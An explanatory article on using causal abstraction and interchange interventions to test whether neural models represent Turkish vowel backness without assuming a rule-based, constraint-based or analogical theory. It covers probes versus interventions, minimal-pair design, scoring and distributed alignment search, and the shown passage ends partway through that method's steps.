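# Testing for intermediate linguistic features in neural models without assuming one linguistic theory

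## Causal models, hidden states and three kinds of linguistic account

Neural networks trained on text or word lists learn many of the regularities that linguists describe. Without being given a grammar, a network trained on Turkish can put the right plural ending on a noun, and one trained on English can choose the right verb form after a subject. Linguists and interpretability researchers (who study what goes on inside such networks) often suspect that the network first computes an intermediate feature, a property of the input such as "the last vowel of the stem is back", and then uses it to choose its output. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing this. The experimenter writes a small model of the supposed computation, changes the supposed feature inside the network, and checks whether the output changes as the small model predicts.

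A theory-neutral version of the test would give a result that people could accept whichever theory of language they hold. "Theory-neutral" describes this aim and isn't the name of an established school or method. The aim is hard to meet because someone has to write down the small model, and the obvious source for it is a linguistic theory.

Outputs alone reveal too little about how a model works, though studying only outputs would avoid the difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Characterization of Vowel Harmony* (2023) reports that a neural language model gave a lower probability to words that break the Turkish vowel pattern than to words that keep it, with a larger gap for Turkish than for any other language in the sample. The model had therefore learned something about the pattern, but how it did so remains an open question. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute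 to each other?*, describes a case in which a simple method may have been enough. A recurrent network preferred "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" to "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?", which looked like knowledge of sentence structure. But a model that predicts each word only from the word before it has the same preference, because "who is" is more frequent than "who crying".

### Hidden states and interventions

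Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and then revises the vectors in a series of steps called layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. A twelve-layer model that processes five tokens therefore produces sixty hidden states, besides the starting vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the revision as a running sum. At each layer one component, attention, moves information between positions; another, the multilayer perceptron, transforms each position separately; and both add their results to what is already there:

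new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + perceptron output

An experimenter can record any of these vectors, overwrite it, and run the remaining layers with the new value. Few other systems that scientists study allow this. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure and set with perfect precision.

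The small model of the supposed computation is a causal model, which is a graph of variables in which a function computes each value from the values of its parents. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first can change the second while everything else is held fixed. Inputs have no parents, outputs have no children, and the variables between them are intermediate. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on its parents. The other functions stay the same, and downstream values are computed from the new value. A causal model therefore determines what would happen under combinations of values that no ordinary input would produce, which a table of inputs and outputs cannot do.

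Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and always gets the total right. A natural guess is that the network first adds *x* and *y* to get a partial sum *S*, keeps *z* separate, and then adds *z* to *S*. In the causal model for this guess, the input (1, 2, 3) gives *S* = 3 and a total of 6, while (4, 5, 6) gives *S* = 9 and a total of 15. If the model processes (1, 2, 3) again with *S* set to 9, its value for the second input, it returns 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct total for either input.

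The experimenter then does the same to the network. They run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the hidden state at the location that supposedly holds the partial sum. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), overwrite that location with the recorded state, and let the network finish. This is an interchange intervention. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses "base" for the input whose processing the experimenter alters, here (1, 2, 3), and "source" for the input that supplies the new value, here (4, 5, 6).

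If the network returns 12, the location behaves like *S*. If it still returns 6, the swap made no difference to the output. If it returns 15, the location probably carried the finished total. One success is only one piece of evidence, because digits from 0 to 9 allow a thousand inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs of base and source. If the network and the causal model agree on all of them, and a corresponding test succeeds for the stored copy of *z*, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

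In a real network, a hidden state usually encodes many properties across the same numbers, so the experimenter has to find the part that represents the feature before swapping it. One method, distributed alignment search, learns this part from examples.

### Decoding a feature and showing that the network uses it

An older way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the hidden state. For the Turkish case, one would collect hidden states for a few thousand nouns, label each by whether the noun's last vowel is back, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. A linear probe has the form *ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state, *W* and *b* are learned parameters, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. According to Barez and colleagues, such work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue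 of the information present in hidden states.

High accuracy means that a simple function can extract the property from *h*, but not necessarily that the later layers do. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that has three hidden units and is small enough to check by hand. The first unit computes *x* + *y*, the second computes *x* + *y* + *z*, and the third copies *z*. The output is the value of the second unit, and the other two have output weights of zero.

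For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3. A probe on the first unit recovers the partial sum without error, and a probe on the third does the same for *z*. This is strong correlational evidence for the partial-sum hypothesis. But when the source's 9 replaces the 3 in the first unit, so that the units hold 9, 6 and 3, the network still returns 6, not the 12 that the hypothesis predicts.

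They found a similar result with BERT, an early transformer, which they fine-tuned to judge the logical relation between two sentences. The intermediate variable they looked for was the relation between the sentences' object noun phrases. Probes found it in nearly all the locations examined, but interchange interventions found only a few where it affected the answer as the causal model predicted. Using selectivity, the usual safeguard for probes, left the results qualitatively the same. Selectivity subtracts the accuracy of a similar probe trained on random labels, to discount what the classifier can simply memorise. It does not correct for information that the network encodes but does not use in the way the causal model specifies, which was the problem here.

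*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) later measured the difference for a probe that sorts statements into true and false in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model. The experiment uses a sparse autoencoder to split hidden states into many simpler components, then deletes some of them. Deleting components that matter both to the probe and to the model's own answer flipped that answer in up to 27% of cases. Deleting the same number of components that matter only to the probe flipped it in 6% of cases, and deleting random components flipped it in 1%.

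A location can also affect a model's prediction when probes recover little from it, so a weak probe result is poor grounds for ruling the location out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens for the objects flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little information about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction.

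Amnesic probing uses a probe to intervene on the network. It removes the probe's direction *w* from the hidden state, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / |*w*|²) *w*, and measures how much the network's performance drops. A large drop suggests that the network used the information, provided that the erasure did not damage something else. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may contain a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another path.

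An interchange intervention tests for a specific output, not only a drop in performance. For example, the base could be the Turkish noun *ev* ("house", plural *evler*) and the source *at* ("horse", plural *atlar*). If the network chooses the plural ending by the backness of the stem's last vowel, then replacing only that feature of the base with its value from the source should make the network produce *evlar*, which is wrong in Turkish and should hardly ever appear in the training data. Like the 12 in the addition example, *evlar* is an output the network would be unlikely to produce otherwise.

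Probes are still useful for generating hypotheses that an intervention then tests, as Barez and colleagues recommend. A post by the Stanford AI Lab similarly describes using probes to narrow down an enormous set of candidate locations and interchange interventions to decide among those that remain. Interventions can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues argue that a feature must pass the intervention test to count as a faithful description of the network, but that passing is not enough. Even so, a claim that a network *uses* a feature now needs evidence from an intervention.

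### Three accounts of the Turkish plural

In Turkish, the vowels *e, i, ö, ü* are front, meaning the tongue is forward in the mouth, and *a, ı, o, u* are back. The plural ending is *-ler* after a front vowel and *-lar* after a back one, as in *evler* (houses) and *atlar* (horses). This pattern, called vowel harmony, applies to most Turkish suffixes. Linguists agree on these facts but disagree about what produces them.

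On a **rule-based account**, a speaker stores one underlying form of the suffix, written *-lAr*, where the capital marks a vowel whose backness is not yet set. A rule then copies the backness of the preceding vowel onto it. Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle gave this kind of theory its classic form in *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968), where ordered rules turn an underlying form into a pronounced one and each rule applies to the previous rule's output. The word for "my horses" shows the intermediate stages: *at+lAr+Im* becomes *atlar+Im*, then *atlarım*, with the last vowel taking its backness from the suffix before it. *Phonology*, an introduction to the field, states such a rule for the Turkish possessive suffix, whose high vowel copies lip rounding as well as backness. It also describes a later variant, autosegmental phonology, in which the two vowels share a single backness value instead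 of one copying it from the other.

A **constraint-based account** compares many candidate outputs at once, instead of rewriting a form in steps, and selects the one that best satisfies a ranked list of constraints. A form may violate any constraint if doing so avoids a worse violation. Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky set this out in *Optimality Theory: Constraint Interaction in Generative Grammar*, which circulated from 1993. Harmonic Grammar, which Géraldine Legendre, Yoshiro Miyata and Smolensky proposed in 1990, is closely related but adds up numerical weights instead of ranking constraints. For example, a grammar might store the suffix as *-lar* and have three constraints, from strongest to weakest: keep the stem's vowels, make neighbouring vowels agree in backness, and keep the suffix's vowel. The candidates for *ev* + *lar* then compare as follows.

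| Candidate | Keep the stem's vowels | Agree in backness | Keep the suffix's vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| *evler* (wins) | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| *evlar* | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| *avlar* | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

The winner violates only the weakest constraint. For *at* + *lar*, the form *atlar* violates none of the constraints. As *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) notes, neural networks motivated Optimality Theory, so the difference between this account and the next is not necessarily one between symbolic and neural approaches.

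On an **emergent account**, there is no separate rule or constraint. A speaker knows many plurals, and a new noun that rhymes with *at* and *kat* ("floor") gets *-lar* because *atlar* and *katlar* do. David Rumelhart and James McClelland made the best-known early case in 1986 with a network that learned English past tenses from examples and contained no explicit rule for forming them. *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025) summarises the connectionist view behind it as the view that linguistic complexity emerges from simple units and connections. Royal Skousen's *Analogical Modeling of Language* (1989) works directly with stored words, and Robert Nosofsky's 1986 theory of categorisation supplies a formula that is easy to adapt to plurals. In its simplest form, the formula gives the probability that a new noun takes *-lar* as its summed similarity to the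 stored nouns with *-lar*, divided by its summed similarity to all stored nouns. Some researchers also take this approach to language models, as in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024).

### What a test takes over from its causal model

The method of Geiger and colleagues starts with a causal model, which they say can be adapted naturally from work in linguistics and cognitive science. This is sensible, but it brings the source's assumptions into the experiment. Even their addition example assumes an order, adding the first two numbers first because a person might. A network could equally well compute *y* + *z* and then add *x*, and its totals would be identical.

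Their illustrative pair cannot separate these two models by the predicted number. With (1, 2, 3) as base and (4, 5, 6) as source, swapping *x* + *y* gives 9 + 3 = 12, and swapping *y* + *z* gives 1 + 11 = 12. Someone who had thought only of the first model would have no reason to notice this. The Stanford AI Lab post uses a better pair, with (1, 3, 5) as base and the same source, for which the two models predict 14 and 12.

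Probing results can depend on the choice of linguistic theory. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) compares probes trained on several schemes for labelling who does what to whom in a sentence, and finds that the scheme affects the results. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) compares two ways of drawing the tree of grammatical dependencies in a sentence, Universal Dependencies (UD) and a variant called SUD. UD fitted the language models better overall, but SUD fitted better for Basque, and there was no clear preference for Finnish, Korean or Turkish. The preferences correlated strongly with the difference in tree height between the two schemes, so part of the apparent preference may reflect the shape of the annotation rather than anything in the network. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) concludes that any linguistic probing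 has to commit to some formalism.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists the analyst's advance choice of properties as a known weakness of probes. Interchange interventions also require the analyst to choose properties in advance. Unlike a probe, an intervention checks whether the network uses the chosen property, but it does not show that the choice was a good one.

The Turkish noun *saat* ("hour") illustrates the difficulty. Its last vowel is a back *a*, but its plural is *saatler*, with the front suffix *-ler*. *A Word Grammar of Turkish with Morphophonemic Rules* gives such loanwords a special vowel, *á*, which surfaces as an ordinary *a* but takes a front suffix. An adherent of the emergent account would more likely say that speakers have stored the plural. An experimenter who wants to include *saat* in the test has to assign it a value. "Back" matches the visible vowel but predicts the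 wrong plural, while "front" predicts the right plural but assumes the hidden vowel of the rule-based grammar. The experimenter could define the feature as "takes *-ler*" without relying on any theory, but the feature would then be little more than another name for the output, and finding it inside the network would show very little.

Full neutrality is therefore probably out of reach for any feature worth testing, but a test can be partly neutral. It can leave open whether the network represents backness as a two-valued symbol or as a matter of degree, whether the value belongs to one vowel or to the word, whether anything like an intermediate form exists, and whether regular and exceptional nouns go through the same process. It must specify which value each input has and what output should follow when that value changes. A causal rule states those two things and makes no claim about how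 the network computes either.

Trained networks appeal to linguists because they start learning without a theory of vowel harmony. If a network comes to use backness as an intermediate variable, that bears on the dispute between the accounts (which, in some cases, predict different results), but only if the experimenter did not build one of them into the test. How much it bears on the dispute is contested. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that a linguistic theory can validly describe linguistic behaviour even if no circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to it, and expresses doubt that interpretability will give clean answers about which algorithms are the real ones. An experiment in *Not-So-Strange Love* makes this doubt reasonable. It instantiated a generative theory of syllable structure in a neural network, and the network still learned languages that the theory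 rules out as impossible, although it needed far more data for them. A search of that network for an absolute prohibition would not have found one, even though the theory had shaped it.

A neutral test is useful even to interpretability researchers who don't care which linguists are right. If an interchange intervention fails, the network may lack the feature, or it may have a version whose boundaries differ from those in the grammar that supplied the labels, for example one that classifies *saat* differently. The fewer assumptions the causal model takes from the grammar, the fewer possible explanations for the failure are unrelated to the network.

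## Writing a feature as a causal rule and choosing minimal pairs

A causal rule is a pair of functions. One of them, *f*, gives the feature's value from the input. The other, *g*, gives the output from the input and that value. For a feature with two values, Sutter and colleagues write the pair as follows, where *X* is the set of inputs and *Y* the set of outputs:

*f*: *X* → {0, 1}

*g*: *X* × {0, 1} → *Y*

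Without an intervention, the causal model maps an input *x* to *g*(*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *f*(*x*) is the feature value. If the base *b* gets its feature value from the source *s*, the causal model outputs *g*(*b*, *f*(*s*)), and the network has to produce the same output after the interchange intervention. Unlike a probe, which tests only *f*, an intervention tests *f* and *g* together, so a failure can come from either.

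For the Turkish plural, the inputs are noun stems and the outputs are plural nouns. Let *f* be 1 if the stem counts as back and 0 if it counts as front. For a regular stem, "counts as back" means that the last vowel is back. Let *g* attach *-lar* if the value is 1 and *-ler* if it is 0. Then:

- *ev* unaltered: *g*(*ev*, 0) = *evler*
- *at* unaltered: *g*(*at*, 1) = *atlar*
- base *ev*, source *at*: *g*(*ev*, 1) = *evlar*
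- base *at*, source *ev*: *g*(*at*, 0) = *atler*

*f* is the same function whether it is written as a table of eight vowel letters, a list of every noun in the dictionary or a sum of similarities, as long as the values are the same.

*g* takes the stem as well as the feature value, although the feature value alone decides between the two suffixes. A language model usually has the stem in its prompt and only supplies what follows. If the experimenter scores only the suffix, the prediction for base *ev* and source *at* is *-lar*, which is also the ending that *at* takes by itself. Overwriting the whole hidden state, instead of one feature, could then count as a success. To rule this out, the output needs another property that should still come from the base.

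The genitive ending ("of the ...") has such a property. Its vowel agrees with the stem's last vowel in lip rounding as well as in backness, so it has four forms where the plural has two. Clements and Sezer, in *Vowel and Consonant Disharmony in Turkish*, give the examples *ipin* (of the rope), *kızın* (of the girl), *yüzün* (of the face) and *pulun* (of the stamp). Suppose the base is *yüz*, whose vowel is front and rounded, and the source is *kız*, whose vowel is back and unrounded. Each of the four endings then indicates a different result.

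| Ending after *yüz* | What the swap transferred |
|---|---|
| *-ün* | neither property |
| *-un* | backness only, as the causal rule predicts |
| *-in* | rounding only |
| *-ın* | both properties |

Neither noun takes *-un* on its own. It plays the same part here as the total of 12 in the addition example.

### The same rule from three accounts

Adherents of all three linguistic accounts could accept this *f* and *g* for regular stems, though they would derive them differently.

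In the rule-based version on the University of Texas at Austin's phonology teaching page *Back harmony with nonhigh suffix vowels*, *f* is the backness of the last stem vowel, and *g* copies it onto the suffix. The rules in *A Word Grammar of Turkish with Morphophonemic Rules* instead check whether a stored suffix vowel may correspond to a certain pronounced vowel, given the pronounced vowel before it. In Clements and Sezer's autosegmental analysis of regular stems, general conventions link the stem's backness value to every vowel that has none yet, so no rule changes one vowel into another. All three descriptions put *-ler* after *ev* and *-lar* after *at*.

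The constraint ranking for *evler* and *atlar* (keep the stem's vowels, agree in backness, keep the suffix's vowel) sorts regular stems in the same way. Deriving *g* from it takes an extra step, because a ranking has nowhere to insert a value from another word. One option is to judge "agree in backness" against the inserted value instead of the stem's own vowel. If that value is back, *evlar* satisfies all three constraints and wins. The experimenter has to add this step to the constraint grammar.

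For a similarity model, imagine a speaker who has stored only *kat* (floor) and *sap* (stalk) with *-lar*, and *el* (hand) and *ip* (rope) with *-ler*. Let similarity be 1 for two nouns that share their last vowel and last consonant, 0.5 if they share only the last vowel, and 0.1 otherwise. Nosofsky's ratio of similarities then gives these probabilities of *-lar*:

- *at*: (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.88
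- *ev*: (0.1 + 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.25

With a cut-off at one half, *f*(*at*) is 1 and *f*(*ev*) is 0, as before. *Minimal Effective Theory for Phonotactic Memory* (2023) describes a related working model in which plural endings are learned correlations between sounds. The model produced *güzeler* as a plural of *güzel* (beautiful). The correct form is *güzeller*, so the word is wrong but the choice of *-ler* over *-lar* is right. Whether the output counts as an error depends on what *Y* contains.

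Since the three accounts agree on these values, an intervention that succeeds on regular stems gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### Assumptions that remain in the rule

The causal rule still makes assumptions, one of which is that the feature has discrete values. The similarity model gave 0.88 and 0.25, and its formula did not include the cut-off that turned them into 1 and 0. If a network represents backness on a continuous scale, a swap may move the value too little to change the suffix, even though the network uses the feature.

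The rule also needs a value for every stem. This is easy in Turkish, which has four front vowels and four back ones. Finnish and Hungarian also have neutral vowels, which can occur in words of either class but which linguists often treat as front. The neural language model in *Information-Theoretic Characterization of Vowel Harmony* did not learn to associate neutral vowels with front ones in either language. An *f* taken from a Finnish grammar could therefore give some stems a value that has no equivalent in the network.

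Sutter and colleagues use a single intermediate variable to keep the exposition simple and note that their results extend to larger graphs. Some Turkish words need more than one. In *geliyorum* (I am coming), the stem *gel* is front, but the *o* of *-iyor* never changes, and the ending after it takes the back form *-um*. In *altıgenler* (hexagons), *altı* (six) is back, but *-gen* is always front, and the plural ending takes the front form *-ler* to match. Backness changes within these words, so a causal model with one variable must either treat *altıgen* as a single stem or leave the word out.

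The experimenter also chooses which variables to consider. A network might sort stems by their final syllable, or by eight unrelated letters, and still pass many tests for backness. The question of whether the experimenter's choice is arbitrary arises when several causal models fit the same network.

Finally, the prediction *evlar* assumes that the network represents the feature separately from the word, so that it can combine *ev* with a value that *ev* never has. If the network has stored *evler* as a unit, there may be no separate feature to swap. In that case, a failed intervention is evidence against the causal rule, but not against the claim that the network has learned the Turkish plural.

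### Four kinds of pair

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in the hypothesised feature and in as little else as possible. Turkish has very close pairs, such as *kir* (dirt) and *kır* (meadow), which differ in writing by one dot, although the *k* is also pronounced slightly differently. If swapping part of the hidden state between them changes the suffix the model produces, few other differences between the words could explain the change.

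For the same reason, *kir* and *kır* cannot show that the swapped part contains only backness. It might contain the whole stem, and the result would be the same, because the rest of the stem is identical in both words. A test therefore also needs pairs that are not minimal and pairs that do not differ in the feature.

| Kind of pair | Base | Source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and output both differ | *ev* | *at* | *evlar* |
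| Stems differ, feature does not | *ev* | *ip* | *evler* |
| Surface cue and feature disagree | *ev* | *saat* | *evler* if *f* follows the plural *saatler*; *evlar* if *f* follows the visible vowel |
| Invented stem as base | *mekat* | *ev* | *mekatler* |
| Invented stem as source | *ev* | *mekat* | *evlar* |

**Feature and output both differ.** These pairs rule out locations that don't influence the suffix. The experimenter should run them in both directions, because a swap that merely damages the hidden state may make the network default to the more frequent suffix. Such a swap would pass in one direction and fail in the other.

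**When the stems differ but the feature does not**, the output must stay the same. If base *ev* with source *ip* yields *ipler*, the swap has moved the stem along with the feature. If it yields *evlar*, the swap has disturbed the choice of suffix even though the value should be unchanged. The genitive allows a finer check. With base *kız* and source *pul*, both back, the output should remain *kızın*, and *kızun* would mean that the swap had moved rounding along with backness.

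**The surface cue and the feature disagree** for *saat* (hour), whose plural is *saatler*. Clements and Sezer list its accusative, *saati*, which also has a front ending, alongside similar nouns such as *harf* (letter), *kalp* (heart) and *petrol*. They argue that the final consonant has its own front value and passes it to the suffix. Their evidence is that no noun of this type ends in a vowel. *A Word Grammar of Turkish with Morphophonemic Rules* uses a special stem vowel instead. Both analyses make *f*(*saat*) = 0, so the experimenter can use that value without choosing between them.

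*Saat* can distinguish this value from the 1 that its visible vowel suggests, but only when it is the source. Inserting its value into *ev* should give *evler* if the value is 0 and *evlar* if it is 1. When *saat* is the base and *at* is the source, the output should be *saatlar* whichever value *saat* has. This second test can still show whether the plural of *saat* depends on the supposed location at all. If the output stays *saatler* while regular nouns change, the network may treat *saat* separately.

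*Petrol* and *karakol* (police station) make a good pair of sources because they end in the same two letters but take different suffix vowels. Clements and Sezer give the accusatives *petrolü*, with a front vowel, and *karakolu*, with a back one. If a location held only the last letters of the stem, both sources would have the same effect on *ev*. The causal rule instead predicts *evler* with *petrol* and *evlar* with *karakol*.

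The experimenter must also decide which speakers' Turkish *f* describes. Clements and Sezer report that some speakers, mostly older ones, use a back ending after *tasdik* (confirmation), although its last vowel is front. Whether such words are exceptions depends on the theory. In *Does Turkish Diss Harmony?*, Pöchtrager (2010) works in a framework that allows no exceptions in phonology and argues that disharmonic words look exceptional only because linguists stated the generalisation wrongly. For choosing pairs, it is enough to define an exception as any stem whose last vowel letter predicts the wrong suffix.

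**Invented stems.** A network may produce *evler* because it has seen *evler* thousands of times, but it has no stored plural for an invented word. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to make such words automatically. It keeps the last vowel and consonant of a real stem and randomly replaces the other letters, vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants, weighted by each letter's frequency in Turkish. For example, it could turn *sanat* (art) into *mekat*.

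Using invented stems rules out memory for whole plurals, but not analogy. *Mekat* still rhymes with *at*, *kat* and *sanat*, and a similarity model uses that rhyme. The procedure also assumes that vowel harmony and consonant assimilation completely determine the suffix, but *saat* is a counterexample. Invented stems made from *saat* and *sanat* would both end in *-at*, but the first should take *-ler*, like *saat*, and the second should take *-lar*. The experimenter should start from regular stems, or check what the network does with each invented word before intervening.

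### When spelling or tokens stand in for the feature

A text model receives letters or pieces of words, not sounds. Turkish spelling has a separate letter for each of the eight vowels, so a network can choose the right plural by learning that four letters go with *-lar* and four with *-ler*. Whether that counts as representing backness is partly a matter of definition. Swapping a stored vowel letter would transfer its class too, so the plural can't show whether a location stores the letter or only the class. The genitive can show this because its suffix also depends on rounding, which would transfer only with the letter.

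The way a model splits words into tokens can also give it a shortcut. If *at* is a frequent token, the network can learn that *lar* tends to follow it without learning a more general class of back stems. Invented stems that keep the last two letters of a real stem will often keep its last token too, so the shortcut can still work on them. Adding stems whose final pieces are new to the network would be a better check.

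The tokeniser may also have a single token for *evler* but none for *evlar*. The intervention then requires the network to switch from one token to two, which is a larger change than replacing a vowel, and it could fail for that reason alone. Some tokenisers also strip diacritics first, which turns *köy* (village) into *koy* (bay) and makes a front-vowel stem look like a back-vowel stem.

In a few cases the spelling doesn't contain enough information for *f* to exist. Clements and Sezer distinguish *kalp* meaning "heart", which takes front endings, from *kalp* meaning "counterfeit", which has a different *l*. *Sol* meaning the musical note and *sol* meaning "left" differ in the same way. The words in each pair are ordinarily spelled the same, and a function can't give two values for one input. The experimenter has to either drop these words or use whole sentences as input, so that the context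 settles the meaning. English *a* and *an* pose a related problem, because the choice depends on the next sound and not the next letter.

### Counting the pairs on which nothing should change

Geiger and colleagues call an ordered pair of base and source successful if the network and the causal model give the same output after the swap, and impactful if the swap changes the causal model's output. The success rates they report for individual locations in BERT cover only interventions that change the output.

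Without this restriction, a location with no influence on the suffix would still succeed on many pairs. For example, 50 back stems and 50 front stems form 10,000 ordered pairs (counting each stem with itself), and base and source have the same backness in 5,000 of them. The location succeeds on all 5,000 because the suffix should not change. It would therefore score 50% over all pairs, but 0% on the impactful pairs alone.

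But a score limited to impactful pairs misses the opposite error, in which a swap changes the output when it should not. If a swap reverses the network's choice of suffix whatever the source is, it succeeds on every impactful pair and fails on every other one, so the score is 100% for a location that does not hold backness. In a less extreme case, the swap moves rounding along with backness. The pair *kız* and *pul* would reveal this in the genitive, but the score excludes the pair because the causal rule predicts no change there.

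Geiger and colleagues also use a measure that includes such pairs. They sampled 1,000 examples and, for each supposed variable and location, ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They then connected two examples if the swap succeeded in both directions, and looked for the largest group in which every example was connected to every other. The group had to contain at least one impactful pair, which is a low requirement because in a task where many swaps leave the answer unchanged, those swaps could make up most of the group's successes.

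Reporting two rates avoids both problems. In the example with 100 stems, the inert location would get 0% on the impactful pairs and 100% on the rest, the reversing one would get 100% and 0%, and a location that held backness and nothing else would get 100% on both. (A parasite feature can also get high scores, so two good rates do not settle the matter.)

### Two features that always agree

The choice of inputs can also hide which feature a network uses. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives the example of a system with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The first input sets an inner variable, which sets the output, and the second input has no effect on the output. Suppose the two inputs always agree, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur.

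A causal model can pass the test, and so count as a valid abstraction, even though it identifies the wrong input as the cause. One such model has a single input, an intermediate variable that copies the input, and an output that copies the intermediate variable. Its intermediate variable is matched to the system's inner variable, but its input is matched to the system's *second* input. On (0, 0), for instance, setting the inner variable to 1 makes the output 1 in both the system and the causal model. The error shows up only on an input such as (1, 0), where the system returns 1 and the causal model predicts 0.

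A list of Turkish nouns can easily fail to distinguish two hypotheses about which vowel a network uses. The University of Texas at Austin's *Root harmony, and more support for the "previous vowel" analysis* lists stems such as *adam* (man), *balta* (axe) and *köprü* (bridge), in which all the vowels agree in backness. For these stems, "the first vowel is back" is true exactly when "the last vowel is back" is true. An experimenter who tested only the first-vowel hypothesis on them would see it succeed even if the network ignored the first vowel.

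Borrowed words distinguish the last-vowel rule from the first-vowel rule. *Limon* (lemon) has a front vowel followed by a back one, and *polis* (police) has the reverse. With *ev* as the base, the last-vowel rule predicts *evlar* for source *limon* and *evler* for source *polis*, and the first-vowel rule predicts the opposite. Clements and Sezer found that such words are common in everyday vocabulary and undergo the other productive sound rules of Turkish, so they need not be treated as marginal.

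Invented stems can also separate the effects of the two vowels if they sound possible. Clements and Sezer cite an experiment by Yavash in which people chose between made-up words with and without harmony. Participants chose the disharmonic sequence *i* then *a* in 13 of 26 trials, as often as its harmonic counterpart, but never chose *ö* then *a*. Invented stems with *i* then *a* are therefore better suited to this test.

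In the comments on the forum post, one commenter objected that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. For any causal model that fits a system on some set of inputs, one can construct another system that behaves the same on that set but differently on one further input. The poster agreed, but said their original point was that the causal model misdescribes the mechanism even on the two inputs where its predictions are right. Another commenter suggested adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the causal model. The poster replied that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good one.

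In the Turkish case, the rule "use the first vowel, provided that all vowels in the stem agree" is a safe way to predict the network's plurals, which is enough for some purposes. Finding out which vowel the network uses still requires testing stems in which the vowels disagree.

Some definitions of causal abstraction include this dependence on the inputs. The stronger form of the relation requires the network and the causal model to agree under every intervention that has a counterpart in the causal model, including some that set hidden states no input would produce. Sutter and colleagues use a version restricted to values from actual source inputs. Geiger and colleagues state that their analysis of BERT is valid only on the subset of inputs where the relation holds.

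Testing only on examples that the network gets right, a common practice, can narrow that set further. Geiger and colleagues intervened only on examples that the network classified correctly, and Sutter and colleagues trained only on pairs that their models solved. This filter is sensible because a swap into a computation that was already going wrong is hard to interpret. But if a network writes *saatlar*, the filter would remove *saat* from its test set, along with *petrol* and *harf* if the network made the same mistake on them. The test set could then contain only stems on which the last vowel letter and the supposed feature agree.

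## Fitting an alignment map and scoring it

With a causal rule and a set of pairs, the experimenter still has to find which part of the hidden state to swap. The simplest choice is a group of neurons, which are the individual numbers in the hidden state. But networks often spread a feature over many neurons, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which deals with this by looking for new coordinates in which the feature is separate from everything else.

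### A feature spread over two neurons

Suppose a hidden state has only two neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The later layers take backness from their sum and lip rounding from their difference:

*u* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂) / √2

*w* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / √2

A positive *u* means back and a positive *w* means rounded. The base, *pul* (stamp), is back and rounded. Its state is (3, 1), which gives *u* = 2.83 and *w* = 1.41. The source, *ip* (rope), is front and unrounded. Its state is (−3, −1), which gives *u* = −2.83 and *w* = −1.41.

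To swap backness alone, the experimenter replaces the base's *u* with the source's value, −2.83, and keeps the base's *w* at 1.41. Converting back with *h*₁ = (*u* + *w*) / √2 and *h*₂ = (*u* − *w*) / √2 gives the state (−1, −3), which is front and rounded. The genitive ending for that combination is *-ün*, as the causal rule predicts. Swapping neurons instead gives different results.

| Swapped part | New state | *u* | *w* | Genitive ending |
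|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 | *-un* |
| *u* | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 1.41 | *-ün* |
| *h*₁ | (−3, 1) | −1.41 | −2.83 | *-in* |
| *h*₂ | (3, −1) | 1.41 | 2.83 | *-un* |
| *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (−3, −1) | −2.83 | −1.41 | *-in* |

Swapping *h*₁ changes both the backness and the rounding of the ending, and swapping *h*₂ changes neither. Someone who tested only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that this network has no separate backness feature.

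Geiger and colleagues give a similar example, a small network that computes "*p* and *q*" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its weights rotate the input by 20°, and it answers "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs, but with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the first neuron's value with its value from the source gives a sum of 1.54 and the answer "false", whereas the causal model with *p* changed to 1 gives "true". If the experimenter rotates the hidden state back by 20° before the replacement, the network and the causal model agree.

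### The procedure step by step

In a real network nobody knows the right coordinates in advance, so DAS has to learn them.

1. Choose a layer and a token position. The hidden state there is a list of *d* numbers, *h*(*b*) for the base and *h*(*s*) for the source.
2. Choose *k*, the number of coordinates that the feature may occupy.
3. Multiply both states by an orthogonal matrix *R*, which changes the coordinates but leaves all lengths and angles as they were.
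4. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source.
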